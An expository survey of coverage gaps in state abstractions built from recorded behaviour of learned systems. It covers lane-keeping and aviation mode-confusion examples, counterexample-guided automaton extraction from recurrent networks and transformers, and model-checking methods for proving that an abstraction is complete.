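# Coverage gaps in state abstractions built from the observed behaviour of learned systems

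## What a state abstraction is and how it can be incomplete

A state abstraction is a small model of a large system. It groups the system's many detailed states into a few abstract states and records which of these can follow which. Engineers usually draw it as circles joined by arrows. For example, an abstraction of a lift controller might group thousands of possible readings of position, speed and door sensor into three states: "idle", "moving" and "doors open".

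Such models are especially useful for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that operates software. Nobody wrote down the rules of such a system, and its internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have no design document to copy the diagram from. Instead, they run the system, record what it does and build the diagram from the recordings. A coverage gap is behaviour that the system can produce but that its abstraction omits or misrepresents because the recordings did not reveal it. How to find such gaps, and whether the most surprising behaviour tends to lie inside them, are open questions. The evidence comes from text classifiers, game-playing programs, a speech recogniser, vehicle controllers and language-model agents.

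### Building an abstraction from recordings

Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, give a clear version of the construction for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence piece by piece and carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each piece to the next. They run the network on many inputs and save each run as a trace, which is the sequence of hidden states with their inputs and outputs. They then project the hidden states onto a few dimensions and cut that space into a grid of equal boxes, each of which is one abstract state. They draw an arrow from box A to box B if and only if some recorded run moved from a state in A to a state in B, and they give the arrows probabilities by counting how often each one occurs under each kind of input. They recommend recording runs on the network's own training data, or a representative part of it.

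In an invented example, a car's lane-keeping system uses a camera to find the painted lines and a neural controller to turn the wheel. The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8, so a centred car has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The controller responds in three consistent patterns, or regimes. Within 0.3 metres of the centre, it makes small adjustments ("track"). Further out, it steers firmly back ("correct"). When the camera has found no markings for two seconds, the controller keeps the wheel where it was ("hold last command"). During shorter interruptions, it steers by an estimate of where the lines are.

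The engineers log fifty hours of driving on a freshly painted motorway. The log records the car's offset from the centre and the steering command ten times a second. The longest interruption in the markings lasts 0.8 seconds, and the offset never exceeds 0.6 metres. The engineers derive two abstract states from this log, "track" and "correct", with arrows both ways and a loop on each. They then check a safety property (a requirement that something bad never happens), which is that the car never strays 0.9 metres from the centre. The property holds in the abstraction because "track" covers offsets up to 0.3 metres, "correct" covers 0.3 to 0.6, and no arrow leads to any other state.

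It fails in the car. Suppose the markings vanish on a straight, the wheel freezes pointing straight ahead two seconds later, and the road then enters a bend of 500 metres radius. At 25 metres per second, the car is about (25*t*)² / (2 × 500) = 0.625*t*² metres off the curve *t* seconds into the bend, so it uses up its 0.9-metre margin in 1.2 seconds.

### Four kinds of gap

The "hold" regime is an *unvisited state*. The car can enter it but never did in any trace, so the diagram has no circle for it. Driving on worse roads would reveal it.

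An *unvisited transition* is a missing arrow between states the diagram already contains. Suppose the engineers then log drives on a road with worn markings. The logs now include "hold", but only on straights, and the markings always return while the car is still centred. The diagram gains an arrow from "hold" to "track" but still lacks one from "hold" to "correct", which the car takes when the markings return after it has drifted half a metre. A count of visited states would show complete coverage despite the missing arrow.

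The original log also contains two *merged regimes*. During a 0.8-second interruption, the controller steers by its estimate of the lane instead of following visible lines. On a straight motorway the estimate is right and the commands look the same, so both ways of steering are grouped into "track". The commands would differ on a bend that began during the interruption, but no trace contains one, so the grouping step had no data to separate the two.

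The last kind is a *variable left out* of the abstraction. Whether the car keeps steering or freezes the wheel depends on the time since the camera last found a line, which the log does not record. More driving would not fix this. Even if the log included "hold", the diagram would show "track" changing to "hold" occasionally and apparently at random, although the car always switches after two seconds without a line. Splitting states cannot fix this either until someone records the timer.

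People, like models, can mispredict a system when they leave out a state variable. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a drive in which Degani set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he overrode it with the accelerator, drove some ten miles at about 60, and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot and expected to coast. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection. The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged and overridden, and no display showed the difference. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver with a complete and accurate diagram of the machine would have had to remember what he had done earlier to predict whether the car would coast or the cruise control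 would take over.

### Total and partial mappings

An abstraction in use needs a rule for detailed states that never appeared in the recordings. A total mapping assigns every possible state to some abstract state, usually the nearest. A partial mapping covers only states that resemble recorded ones and returns "unknown" for the rest.

In the bend, the car is half a metre off centre with its wheel straight. In the log, an offset of half a metre always came with firm steering back towards the middle. A total mapping that uses only offset therefore returns "correct", and the diagram predicts a return to "track" while the car keeps drifting outwards. A partial mapping that requires offset and steering together to resemble a recorded pair returns "unknown" as soon as the offset passes 0.3 metres, about 0.7 seconds into the bend and half a second before the wheels reach the line. The partial mapping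 is modestly better. On the straight before the bend, "hold" and "track" produce the same offset and steering, so both mappings return "track".

Researchers sometimes deliberately build an abstraction that never returns "unknown". *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that displays a text-classifying recurrent network as a diagram for programmers to debug. An earlier method divided the hidden vectors into intervals, and new vectors could fall outside every interval. The paper lists these unknown states as a limitation and replaces the intervals with a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters that together cover every vector. This is a reasonable choice for a tool whose users want to trace any sentence through some 40 states. (A mixture also gives a density for each vector, so a threshold on the density would bring "unknown" back.) The abstracted models agreed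 with the original networks on 99%, 97% and 85% of the test data in three language tasks. These figures are averages over ordinary test text, so they would be the same even if an abstracted model were entirely wrong on a kind of input that the test text lacks.

A human operator's mental model of a machine can also work as a total mapping, and this results in mode confusion. A mode is a regime that operators or designers treat as a distinct setting, and mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode an automated system is in, and therefore about what it will do next. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses an incident from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet in an MD-88 and had armed the altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height.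 A pilot might plausibly think that one setting controls how the aircraft climbs and the armed capture controls where it stops. But the autopilot has a further mode, a levelling-off phase that it enters by itself near the target height, disarming the capture as it does so. The captain changed the climb rate a tenth of a second after that switch. In the two-part model this would alter only the speed of the climb, but it actually cancelled the levelling-off, with no capture left to replace it. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and levelled at about 5,500. The captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the capture had armed and then disarmed itself, and the only cue was a display window that went blank.

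The two-part model has no state for the levelling-off phase, so it represents that phase as the nearest state, "climbing with capture armed", and every later prediction starts from there. Rushby wrote the autopilot and the mental model as two state machines and ran them side by side in a program that explores all reachable states. In about a quarter of a second, the program produced the sequence that had surprised the captain. Rushby made up the mental model as a reasonable guess at what pilots assume, and he does not claim that his version of the autopilot matches the real one.

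### Covering the traces and covering the system

An abstraction over-approximates a system when it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, call this relation behavioural inclusion, meaning that every output sequence of the system is also an output sequence of the abstraction. With inclusion, if no path through the diagram breaks a safety property, the car never breaks it either, because everything the car can do is a path through the diagram. Extra paths can only cause false alarms here, as Rushby explains, because any flaw in the system also appears in the looser description.

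An abstraction built from recordings gives a weaker guarantee, which Du and colleagues state precisely when they say that their model "over-approximates the observed traces". Let *R* be the set of recorded sequences, *S* the set of all sequences the system can produce, and *A* the set of all sequences the abstraction allows. *R* lies inside *A* by construction, and inside *S* because the recordings are real. The safety argument needs *S* to lie inside *A*, which does not follow from these two facts.

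This is easy to miss because *A* is usually much larger than *R*, which makes the model look cautious. The lane-keeping diagram, for example, permits the car to stay in "correct" for an hour, which it never did and presumably cannot do. The extra sequences all come from splicing together pieces of different recordings. Splicing only recombines arrows that some run has already taken, so it never produces the arrow into "hold".

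Researchers who have access to the system's equations can prove inclusion separately. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) shrinks a network by merging neurons, but only some pairs can be merged, because merging the wrong pair gives a smaller network that does not over-approximate the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) applies a proof about the small network to the large one only if a second proof establishes that the small network over-approximates the large one. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) is closest to building an abstraction from recordings, since it fits a network to the system's dynamics at a finite set of sample points. The fitted network is only a guess that agrees with its samples, so a solver checks the fit over the whole continuous domain, and the method repeats both steps until the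 check succeeds.

Coppola and colleagues build their abstraction without equations. Each abstract state is a window of ℓ successive outputs, and one window can follow another only if the two overlap, so "track, correct" can precede only a window that begins with "correct". The abstraction includes every behaviour of the system as long as its states contain every window of length ℓ that the system can produce. For the car with ℓ = 2, the log contains all four combinations of "track" and "correct" but not "track, hold". Even when runs are endless, completeness depends only on a finite list of short windows, and sampling theory can bound the probability that a new run will contain a window missing from those collected. The bound applies only to runs whose starting conditions come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. It does not cover behaviour that has zero probability under that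 distribution, such as their example of a system balanced exactly on an unstable equilibrium.

### When the conditions of use change

A car may encounter "hold" on an ordinary day because fifty hours of logging were too few. It may also encounter it because conditions on the road differ from those during logging, which is distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these two causes. They define a shift as requiring a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the data, so poor coverage under unchanged mechanisms is a different problem.

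They split one step of interaction between an agent and its surroundings into five components, any of which can change alone. Two are the reward and the way hardware or software carries out the policy, but the other three matter most for the lane-keeping car. The distribution of starting states changes when drivers switch the system on along roads with worn paint. The transition dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the present state and action, change on ice, where the same turn of the wheel moves the car less. The observation mechanism, meaning the probability of each observation given the true state, changes when mud on the lens hides the lines. Worn paint and a muddy lens can both bring on "hold". Ice gives the familiar regime "correct" a new outcome without adding a regime, since the car may now slide past 0.6 metres before it comes back.

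Some shifts do not show in the observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left in 70% of runs before the shift, and its camera is accurate. After the shift, it starts on the left in only 30% of runs, but the camera mirrors the image, so the image still shows "left" 70% of the time. A partial mapping that received only images would have no basis for returning "unknown" until the agent moved and its mirrored movements exposed the change. Robustness to one kind of shift is poor evidence of robustness to another. Across published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the component that had changed. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation mechanism.

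### Is surprising behaviour most likely in unseen regimes?

Engineers who worry about coverage gaps often make the stronger claim that surprising behaviour is most likely in regimes missing from the traces. Behaviour is surprising if it departs from what the operator's or engineer's model predicts. One reason for the claim is that training corrects a network's errors only in situations that occur in training. Another is that even correct behaviour can surprise operators in a regime they have never encountered.

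The first support depends on the traces behind the abstraction covering the same regimes as the training data. This roughly holds if the builders record the network on its training data, as Du and colleagues did. If they record a few weeks of ordinary use instead, a regime may be absent from the diagram even though the network trained on it for thousands of hours.

Aviation provides good evidence for the second support. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission with a flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. Coordination between pilot and automation broke down mainly in non-normal, time-critical situations. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, and only four of the twenty handled the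 automation entirely correctly. When the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides its descent, a failure much like losing the lane markings, about half did not know how the automation would respond, and many had trouble even noticing the loss. Sarter and Woods argue that well-engineered automation works well in routine situations, so its problems show up in complicated ones that any single pilot rarely meets. Rushby cites a related suggestion by Javaux and Polson that people unconsciously drop the rarely used parts of a system from their mental models. A pilot's mental model would then itself be an abstraction with coverage gaps.

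The awkward situations in the simulator were both rare and rushed, so the study cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of time pressure. The flight management system was also designed by people and had documented modes, so the pilots' trouble with it is not evidence about whether a trained network misbehaves in situations where it had little training data.

The main doubt about the claim is that an unseen regime is not necessarily abnormal. A network may generalise well to a regime that nobody recorded. The "hold" regime is harmless on a straight road, and its designers may have chosen it deliberately. Rushby makes the same point about the levelling-off mode. A good mental model leaves out details that the operator does not need, so the mode's absence from the pilot's model does not by itself mean that the mode will surprise the pilot. Only comparing the pilot's model with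 the actual system can show whether it will.

Surprises also occur in familiar regimes. Degani had engaged the cruise control himself that same evening. The MD-88's levelling-off mode comes on whenever the aircraft nears its target with the capture armed, so it can hardly have been new to the autopilot's regular users. But they may never have changed the climb rate during it, which would make that change an unvisited transition between known states. An engineer who looked only for unseen regimes would have missed both cases.

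The claim could also mean either that surprises occur at a higher rate in unseen regimes or that most surprises occur there. Suppose a car spends one hour in a thousand in unseen regimes and surprises its driver in 5% of those hours, against 0.1% of all the others. The rate is fifty times higher in the unseen regimes, yet about 95% of all surprises still happen in familiar ones, because the car spends nearly all its time there. The two supports bear on the rate, which is also more useful to someone deciding where to search. To establish that the rate is higher, researchers would have to search seen and unseen regimes equally hard and count the surprises in each. Searching only the unseen regimes can show that surprises exist there, but not that they are more frequent.

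## Recurrent text classifiers: refining an automaton with counterexamples

Researchers can run a text classifier on any string they choose, so they can search for gaps more actively than they could with a fixed set of recordings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this to find errors in an abstraction while they were still building it.

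They worked with recurrent networks, which were then central to language processing but have since been largely replaced by transformers. Each network read a string one character at a time and then accepted or rejected it. They wanted to abstract each network into a deterministic finite automaton, a state machine in which every state is either accepting or rejecting and has exactly one outgoing arrow for each character. The automaton classifies a string by following the arrow for each character in turn, and accepts the string if the path ends in an accepting state. The set of strings that a network or an automaton accepts is its language.

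### Partitions fixed in advance

Earlier methods divided the space of hidden vectors first and then read off the arrows. In 1996, Omlin and Giles used a grid much like Du and colleagues' later one. It splits each of the vector's *d* dimensions into *q* intervals, which gives *q*ᵈ boxes. Their program starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each possible character, and notes the box where the new vector lands. It repeats this from each new box until it finds no more. The first vector to land in a box determines whether the whole box accepts and where all its arrows lead. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, say this shortcut assumes continuity, meaning that a small change in the current vector makes only a small change in the next one.

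The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of hidden values. Omlin and Giles demonstrated the method on networks with 8 hidden values, which give 256 boxes at *q* = 2. The smallest networks in the 2018 experiments gave 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss and colleagues ran the older method on networks trained on small artificial languages, and it did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata it had built by then often had over 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered. But with so many boxes, each vector may have had its own, in which case the automaton was little more than a list of the vectors visited.

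Other researchers used k-means clustering, which sorts a sample of hidden vectors, often collected by running the network on its training set, into *k* groups around *k* central points. Clustering gives much smaller automata, but the user has to choose *k* beforehand. If *k* is too small, one cluster combines situations that the network treats differently, and nothing in the procedure detects the mistake. Users therefore ran the extraction with several values of *k* and used a rule of thumb to pick the automaton that seemed best. Du and colleagues' grid and the Gaussian mixture in *DeepSeer* also fix the partition before adding transitions between states, so they share this weakness.

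### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues instead started from a guess at the automaton and divided the hidden space only where checking the guess required it. The guesses came from L\*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which infers an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query submits one string and returns whether the target accepts it. An equivalence query submits a whole automaton and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the target disagree. Membership queries alone are not enough. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that finitely many membership answers generally do not identify a whole language.

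L\* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that gets different answers after them. This is the right notion of a state because of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives as the basis of the algorithm. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation gets the same answer after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton for a language exists exactly when strings fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group.

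For example, suppose the target accepts strings of *a* and *b* that contain an even number of each. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), a paper on learning automata from robot trajectories, uses the same language as its illustration. L\* first queries the empty string, "a" and "b". The target accepts the empty string and rejects the other two, so L\* needs at least two states, one accepting and one rejecting. It then queries "aa" and "ab" to find where the transitions from the rejecting state lead, and proposes a two-state automaton.

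This automaton has merged "a" with "b", because the target rejects both. It therefore rejects "bb", which the target accepts, and an equivalence query can return "bb" as a counterexample. L\* now tries the continuation "b" after every string in its table. The target accepts "bb" but rejects "ab", so "a" and "b" must lead to different states. The next proposal has three states and still merges "a" with "ab". It wrongly accepts "aba", and that counterexample supplies the continuation "a", which separates them. In the finished table, each entry is the target's answer to the row's string followed by the column's continuation:

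| String so far | No continuation | Then "b" | Then "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | reject | accept |
| b | reject | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | reject | reject |

All four rows differ, so the automaton has four states, and it is correct.

L\* proposes an automaton only when its table is closed, which means that adding a character to any row's string always leads to a row already in the table. Every state then has an arrow for every character, so the automaton cannot have missing arrows like those in the lane-keeping diagram. If the automaton is wrong, at least one of its states merges strings that the target distinguishes. L\* uses a counterexample to find such a state and splits it with a new continuation.

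Choosing the inputs also makes the computation much easier. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. With membership and equivalence queries, L\* finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in its number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample.

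### Two hypotheses explored in parallel

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, note that whether a recurrent network and an automaton are equivalent is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. One can instead try random strings until the network and the automaton disagree, but this takes a long time when the proposed automaton is nearly right.

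Weiss and colleagues instead built a second automaton from the network itself, using Omlin and Giles's exploration on a very coarse partition. Both automata are hypotheses about the same network, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. The program explores them together, starting from the empty string and extending it one character at a time, shortest strings first. For each string, it records the region that contains the network's hidden vector and the state that the L\* proposal has reached. Each region should correspond to only one state of the proposal.

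When the network accepts a string that the proposed automaton rejects, or the reverse, the program immediately returns that string to L\* as a counterexample.

The subtler conflict occurs when two strings land in the same region but lead the proposal to different states. The proposal is always the smallest automaton for its language, so there is some continuation that it accepts from one of those states and rejects from the other. The program appends this continuation to both strings and runs the extended strings through the network. If the network disagrees with the proposal on either one, the proposal is wrong and that extended string is the counterexample. If the network agrees on both, it classifies the two extended strings differently, so the program splits the region.

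Suppose, for example, that L\* has proposed an automaton that accepts balanced brackets nested at most one deep. "(" leads to a state for one open bracket, and "((" leads to a dead state, a rejecting state that no further character can leave. Suppose also that the partition still puts both strings in the same region. Appending ")" separates the two states, because the automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()". The network does too, so the program splits the region. The exploration starts again and reaches "(()", which has one open bracket, just like "(". The network's vectors for these two strings lie in the same region, but the automaton puts "(()" in the dead state. Appending ")" to each string gives "()" and "(())". The network accepts both, but the automaton rejects "(())", so the program returns "(())" to L\* as a counterexample.

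To split a region, the program fits a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two sets of points by as wide a margin as possible. Each such split adds exactly one region, however long the hidden vector is. The program starts with a single region, so the two hypotheses could easily match while both were still tiny, wrong automata. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues supplied one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples from the start. They also made the first split much more aggressive, cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differed most.

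Every counterexample in this scheme is a string that the network itself classifies differently from the proposed automaton. Every state of the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in how the network classifies strings. If the automaton is large, the network's behaviour is at least that complicated, and a badly chosen partition is not the cause.

### Balanced parentheses

The main test used strings of lower-case letters and round brackets, which a network should accept only if the brackets balance. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks, a GRU and an LSTM (two common designs of recurrent network), on about 44,600 strings each, with balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep. They made the negative examples by slightly altering the positive ones. Both networks classified all their training strings correctly. The researchers then gave L\* 400 seconds on each network and answered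 its equivalence queries either by refining a partition or by random sampling.

| Network | Equivalence queries answered by | Agreement with the network on the training set | Greatest depth balanced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Refinement | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Refinement | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Nearly every automaton that L\* proposed recognised balanced brackets correctly up to some fixed depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. On the GRU, refinement found "))" in 1.1 seconds, "(())" in 1.2 seconds and "((()))" in 2.1 seconds, and went on to find increasingly deep nests. Random sampling found "))" in 0.4 seconds and "(()i)ma" after another 32.6 seconds, but no further counterexamples. On the LSTM, it found a third after nearly four more minutes, a 24-character string nested three deep.

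The difference arises because random sampling rarely produces balanced strings with deep nesting. The alphabet has 28 characters, so a random ten-character string has about one chance in 4,600 of being balanced and nested two deep, and about one in three million of being balanced and nested three deep. The sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. Almost all of these were unbalanced, and even a crude automaton correctly rejects them.

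No finite automaton can check that brackets balance to unlimited depth, because it would need a separate state for each level. Every automaton in the table therefore misdescribes a network that can count deeper than the automaton can. The agreement figures barely show this. Agreement of 99.98% means about nine disagreements in each training set, even though the training strings went three levels deeper than the automata could track. Like *DeepSeer*'s, these figures are averages over one particular set of strings.

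The second-to-last counterexample for the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Earlier counterexamples had corrected the automaton, but this one exposed an error in the network that 44,697 training strings had not revealed. The best automata from the k-means method, which used up to 100 clusters of training-set vectors, roughly recognised balanced brackets to depth three but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

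### The email classifier

Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses made of letters, digits, "@" and ".". It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Starting from the valid address "0@m.com", the search produced seven more counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. The network rightly rejected four of them, which the current automaton wrongly accepted. The network wrongly accepted the other three, "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". None of these contains an "@", and "5x.nem" also lacks a permitted suffix.

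Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the address supplied at the start. A random string over this 38-character alphabet ends in ".net" about once in two million tries, so almost every sampled string was one that both the network and the automaton reject. The k-means method did worse. It returned an automaton that rejects every string, even with up to 100 clusters built from training data that was half valid addresses.

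Refinement did not produce a usable automaton either. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed one with 134 states, but its agreement with the network on the training set was close to chance, and the next round of refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. The search exposed a coverage gap in the early automata but could not close it. For someone deciding whether to trust the classifier, the three bad addresses are probably more useful than a finished automaton.

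Weiss and colleagues describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect training and test scores. These networks made no mistakes on their training strings, so any mistake the search found had to lie outside them. The frequency of such cases therefore does not show that errors are more common in unfamiliar inputs than in familiar ones.

### Agreement without equivalence

The program stops when the two hypotheses agree, but the network may still differ from both, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. They trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states, and in 36 cases the two hypotheses converged on exactly the language used for training. In one of the other cases, the hypotheses converged on a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, and the automaton matched the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues suggest a more aggressive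 first split when ordinary sampling shows that an automaton is too simple.

An incomplete automaton can agree with a network on all its training and test data. One network was trained on a counting task to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them, and it scored 100% on 20,000 training and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the correct automaton for this language, which agreed with the network on all of these strings. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "aca11", which is outside the language. An engineer who had stopped at the first plausible automaton would have missed this error. When the 400 seconds ran out, the automaton had 118 states and the two hypotheses still did not agree.

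### Later variations and transformers

Later researchers have mostly changed how the program answers equivalence queries. Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machines with flat boundaries (hyperplanes), which take less computation. They sometimes start from k-means clusters to reduce the number of splits, and later conflicts can still correct those clusters.

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues look for counterexamples without using the hidden vectors. They use conformance testing, in which the proposed automaton guides the choice of test strings. Conformance testing can prove equivalence, but only if the tested system has no more states than the proposed automaton, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains for the classic W-method. It is hard to know whether a neural network meets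 this condition.

*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in extracting simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. For their entry, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) considered KV, a relative of L\* that needs as many rounds of proposals as the automaton has states. KV therefore depends more on testing, but the user can stop it early when no finite automaton fits the network's behaviour. L\* ran out of time on the email classifier in this situation.

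Transformers do not carry a hidden state from one character to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene use the vector just before the output layer instead. They otherwise keep the 2018 method. They extract Moore machines, in which each state has a fixed output that need not be "accept" or "reject". They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 characters from seven simple languages. When a transformer had learned its language, the extraction usually recovered the right machine in a fraction of a second.

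The exception was parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones. The transformers predicted it correctly for only about the first 17 characters on average, yet the extraction returned the correct parity machine in two of three runs. Across the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 49.6% of the last ten positions in 100-character test strings, about what chance would give. The extraction missed the transformers' failure on long strings, which an ordinary test revealed, probably because the exploration tries short strings first and stops once it has followed the arrows out of every region. A parity machine has only two states, so a few short strings can be enough to confirm it.

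The same paper has more direct evidence on whether networks fail in states that their training never reached. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings that belong to the language being learned. These strings never enter a dead state, because a string that does can no longer belong to the language. For the language of strings made up entirely of ones, these transformers had 0% accuracy on the last ten positions of the test strings, compared with 100% for transformers whose training had included the dead state. Accuracy fell in much the same way for the two bracket languages. For two other languages, which have no dead state, accuracy was 100% and 99.2%.

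This is close to the comparison needed to test the claim about unseen regimes, because the coverage of the training data changes while the language and architecture stay the same. It supports a higher error rate in unseen regimes, at least for very small networks and a state wholly absent from training. The extraction handled this gap well. For the language of ones, the extracted machines matched the transformers on every test position and had no dead state, so the researchers could see exactly what the transformers had failed to learn. L\* exposed this because it tries every character after every state, including characters that never followed that state in the training data.

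That advantage disappears if the learner filters its own queries. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examines a method that extracts grammars instead of finite automata. A grammar with two rules can describe balanced brackets at every depth, so grammars remove the depth limit of the 2018 automata. But the method queries the network only on strings whose brackets match, and it records every other string as rejected.

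Da Silva and Yovine first made the method independent of the network's hidden vectors by answering equivalence queries with random samples. At the *i*-th equivalence query, their program draws

*n* = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

samples and accepts the proposal if it finds no disagreement. The probability that it ever accepts a proposal that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the sampling distribution is then at most δ. With both set to 0.05, as in their transformer experiment, the formula asks for 74 samples at the first query. However, the guarantee compares the proposal with the recorded answers, which include the automatic rejections. If the network accepts unmatched strings, drawing more samples will not reveal it.

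They tested this on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. The filtered method used 136 membership queries and returned the correct two-rule grammar. They then removed the filter for unmatched strings and used the network's outputs to guide further queries. The network accepted 9,535 of 12,001 queries with unmatched strings, divided fairly evenly between strings with too many opening brackets and strings with too many closing ones. As a control, they ran the unfiltered method on 15 artificial targets known to accept only matched strings, and the targets rejected all 24,228 unmatched queries. The grammar extracted from the transformer without the filter still described only matched strings. The network's other behaviour appeared in the larger automaton underlying the grammar, which grew from 2 states to 53.

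The 9,535 acceptances amount to 79% of the queries. Each acceptance steered the learner towards further queries, so the strings were not a random sample, and the percentage does not estimate how often the network accepts unmatched strings in general. Da Silva and Yovine note that measuring that rate would require drawing unmatched strings from a fixed distribution, independently of what the learner had found.

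## When refinement can be shown complete and when it cannot

The searches on text classifiers stopped when time ran out or when two hypotheses about the network agreed, and neither outcome proves that an automaton is complete. Whether an analyst can prove completeness depends on what they can access. They can check the abstraction against the code if they have the system's program, but if they have only logs, or can run the system but not look inside it, they have to assume something about behaviour not yet observed.

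### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

Many methods for repairing an abstraction follow a loop that Edmund Clarke and colleagues published in 2000 for model checking, the exhaustive search of reachable states that Rushby used on the autopilot. The analyst starts with a coarse abstraction that allows everything the system can do, and searches it for a path that violates the safety property. If there is no such path, the system satisfies the property. If there is one, the analyst checks whether the detailed system can take it. If it can, the fault is real. Otherwise the path is spurious, because some abstract state has merged detailed states that behave differently. The analyst splits that state to remove the path, and searches again.

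In the abstraction of a lift controller, for instance, the state "moving" might cover both full speed and the slow approach to a floor. The diagram has an arrow from "moving" to "doors open", so it contains a path on which the doors open at full speed. The real controller takes that arrow only at the end of the approach. Splitting "moving" into "travelling" and "approaching" removes the path. (Verification papers call such a path a counterexample even before anyone has tried it on the system. "Alarm" is a safer word, since some alarms are false.)

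The refinement loop needs a detailed model for checking alarms and an initial abstraction that includes everything the system can do, and recordings provide neither. The loop also only removes paths, but a coverage gap is usually a path that the system can follow and the abstraction lacks, so repairing it means adding behaviour.

### Checking the abstraction against the program

Jeppu, Melham and Kroening use the source code to add the missing behaviour in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking* (DATE 2022). They start from ordinary traces and use any learning program that returns an automaton accepting all of them. Each arrow of the automaton is labelled with a condition on the recorded variables, such as "temperature above the threshold and cooler on". From the automaton they derive completeness conditions, one for each state and one for the program's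 first step. The condition for a state is that whenever the recorded variables fit the label of an arrow into the state and the program takes one step, the new values fit the label of some arrow out of it.

A model checker for C programs then tests each condition against the code. It considers every set of values that fits the incoming label, including values that never occur in a trace. Suppose the lane-keeping controller were a short C program and the log recorded its current regime. The condition for "track" would be that a step from "track" always ends in "track" or "correct". The checker would find a step that ends in "hold" without anyone having to drive on a worn road, by setting the timer to just under two seconds and supplying one more camera frame without lines.

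If all the conditions hold, the automaton allows every trace that the program can produce. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose the program can produce a trace that the automaton does not allow. The trace then runs through the automaton only as far as some state *q*. The last values fitted an arrow into *q*. The program produced the next values in one step, but they fit no arrow out of *q*, so the condition for *q* is false. The conditions therefore establish that *S* is included in *A*, which recordings alone cannot do.

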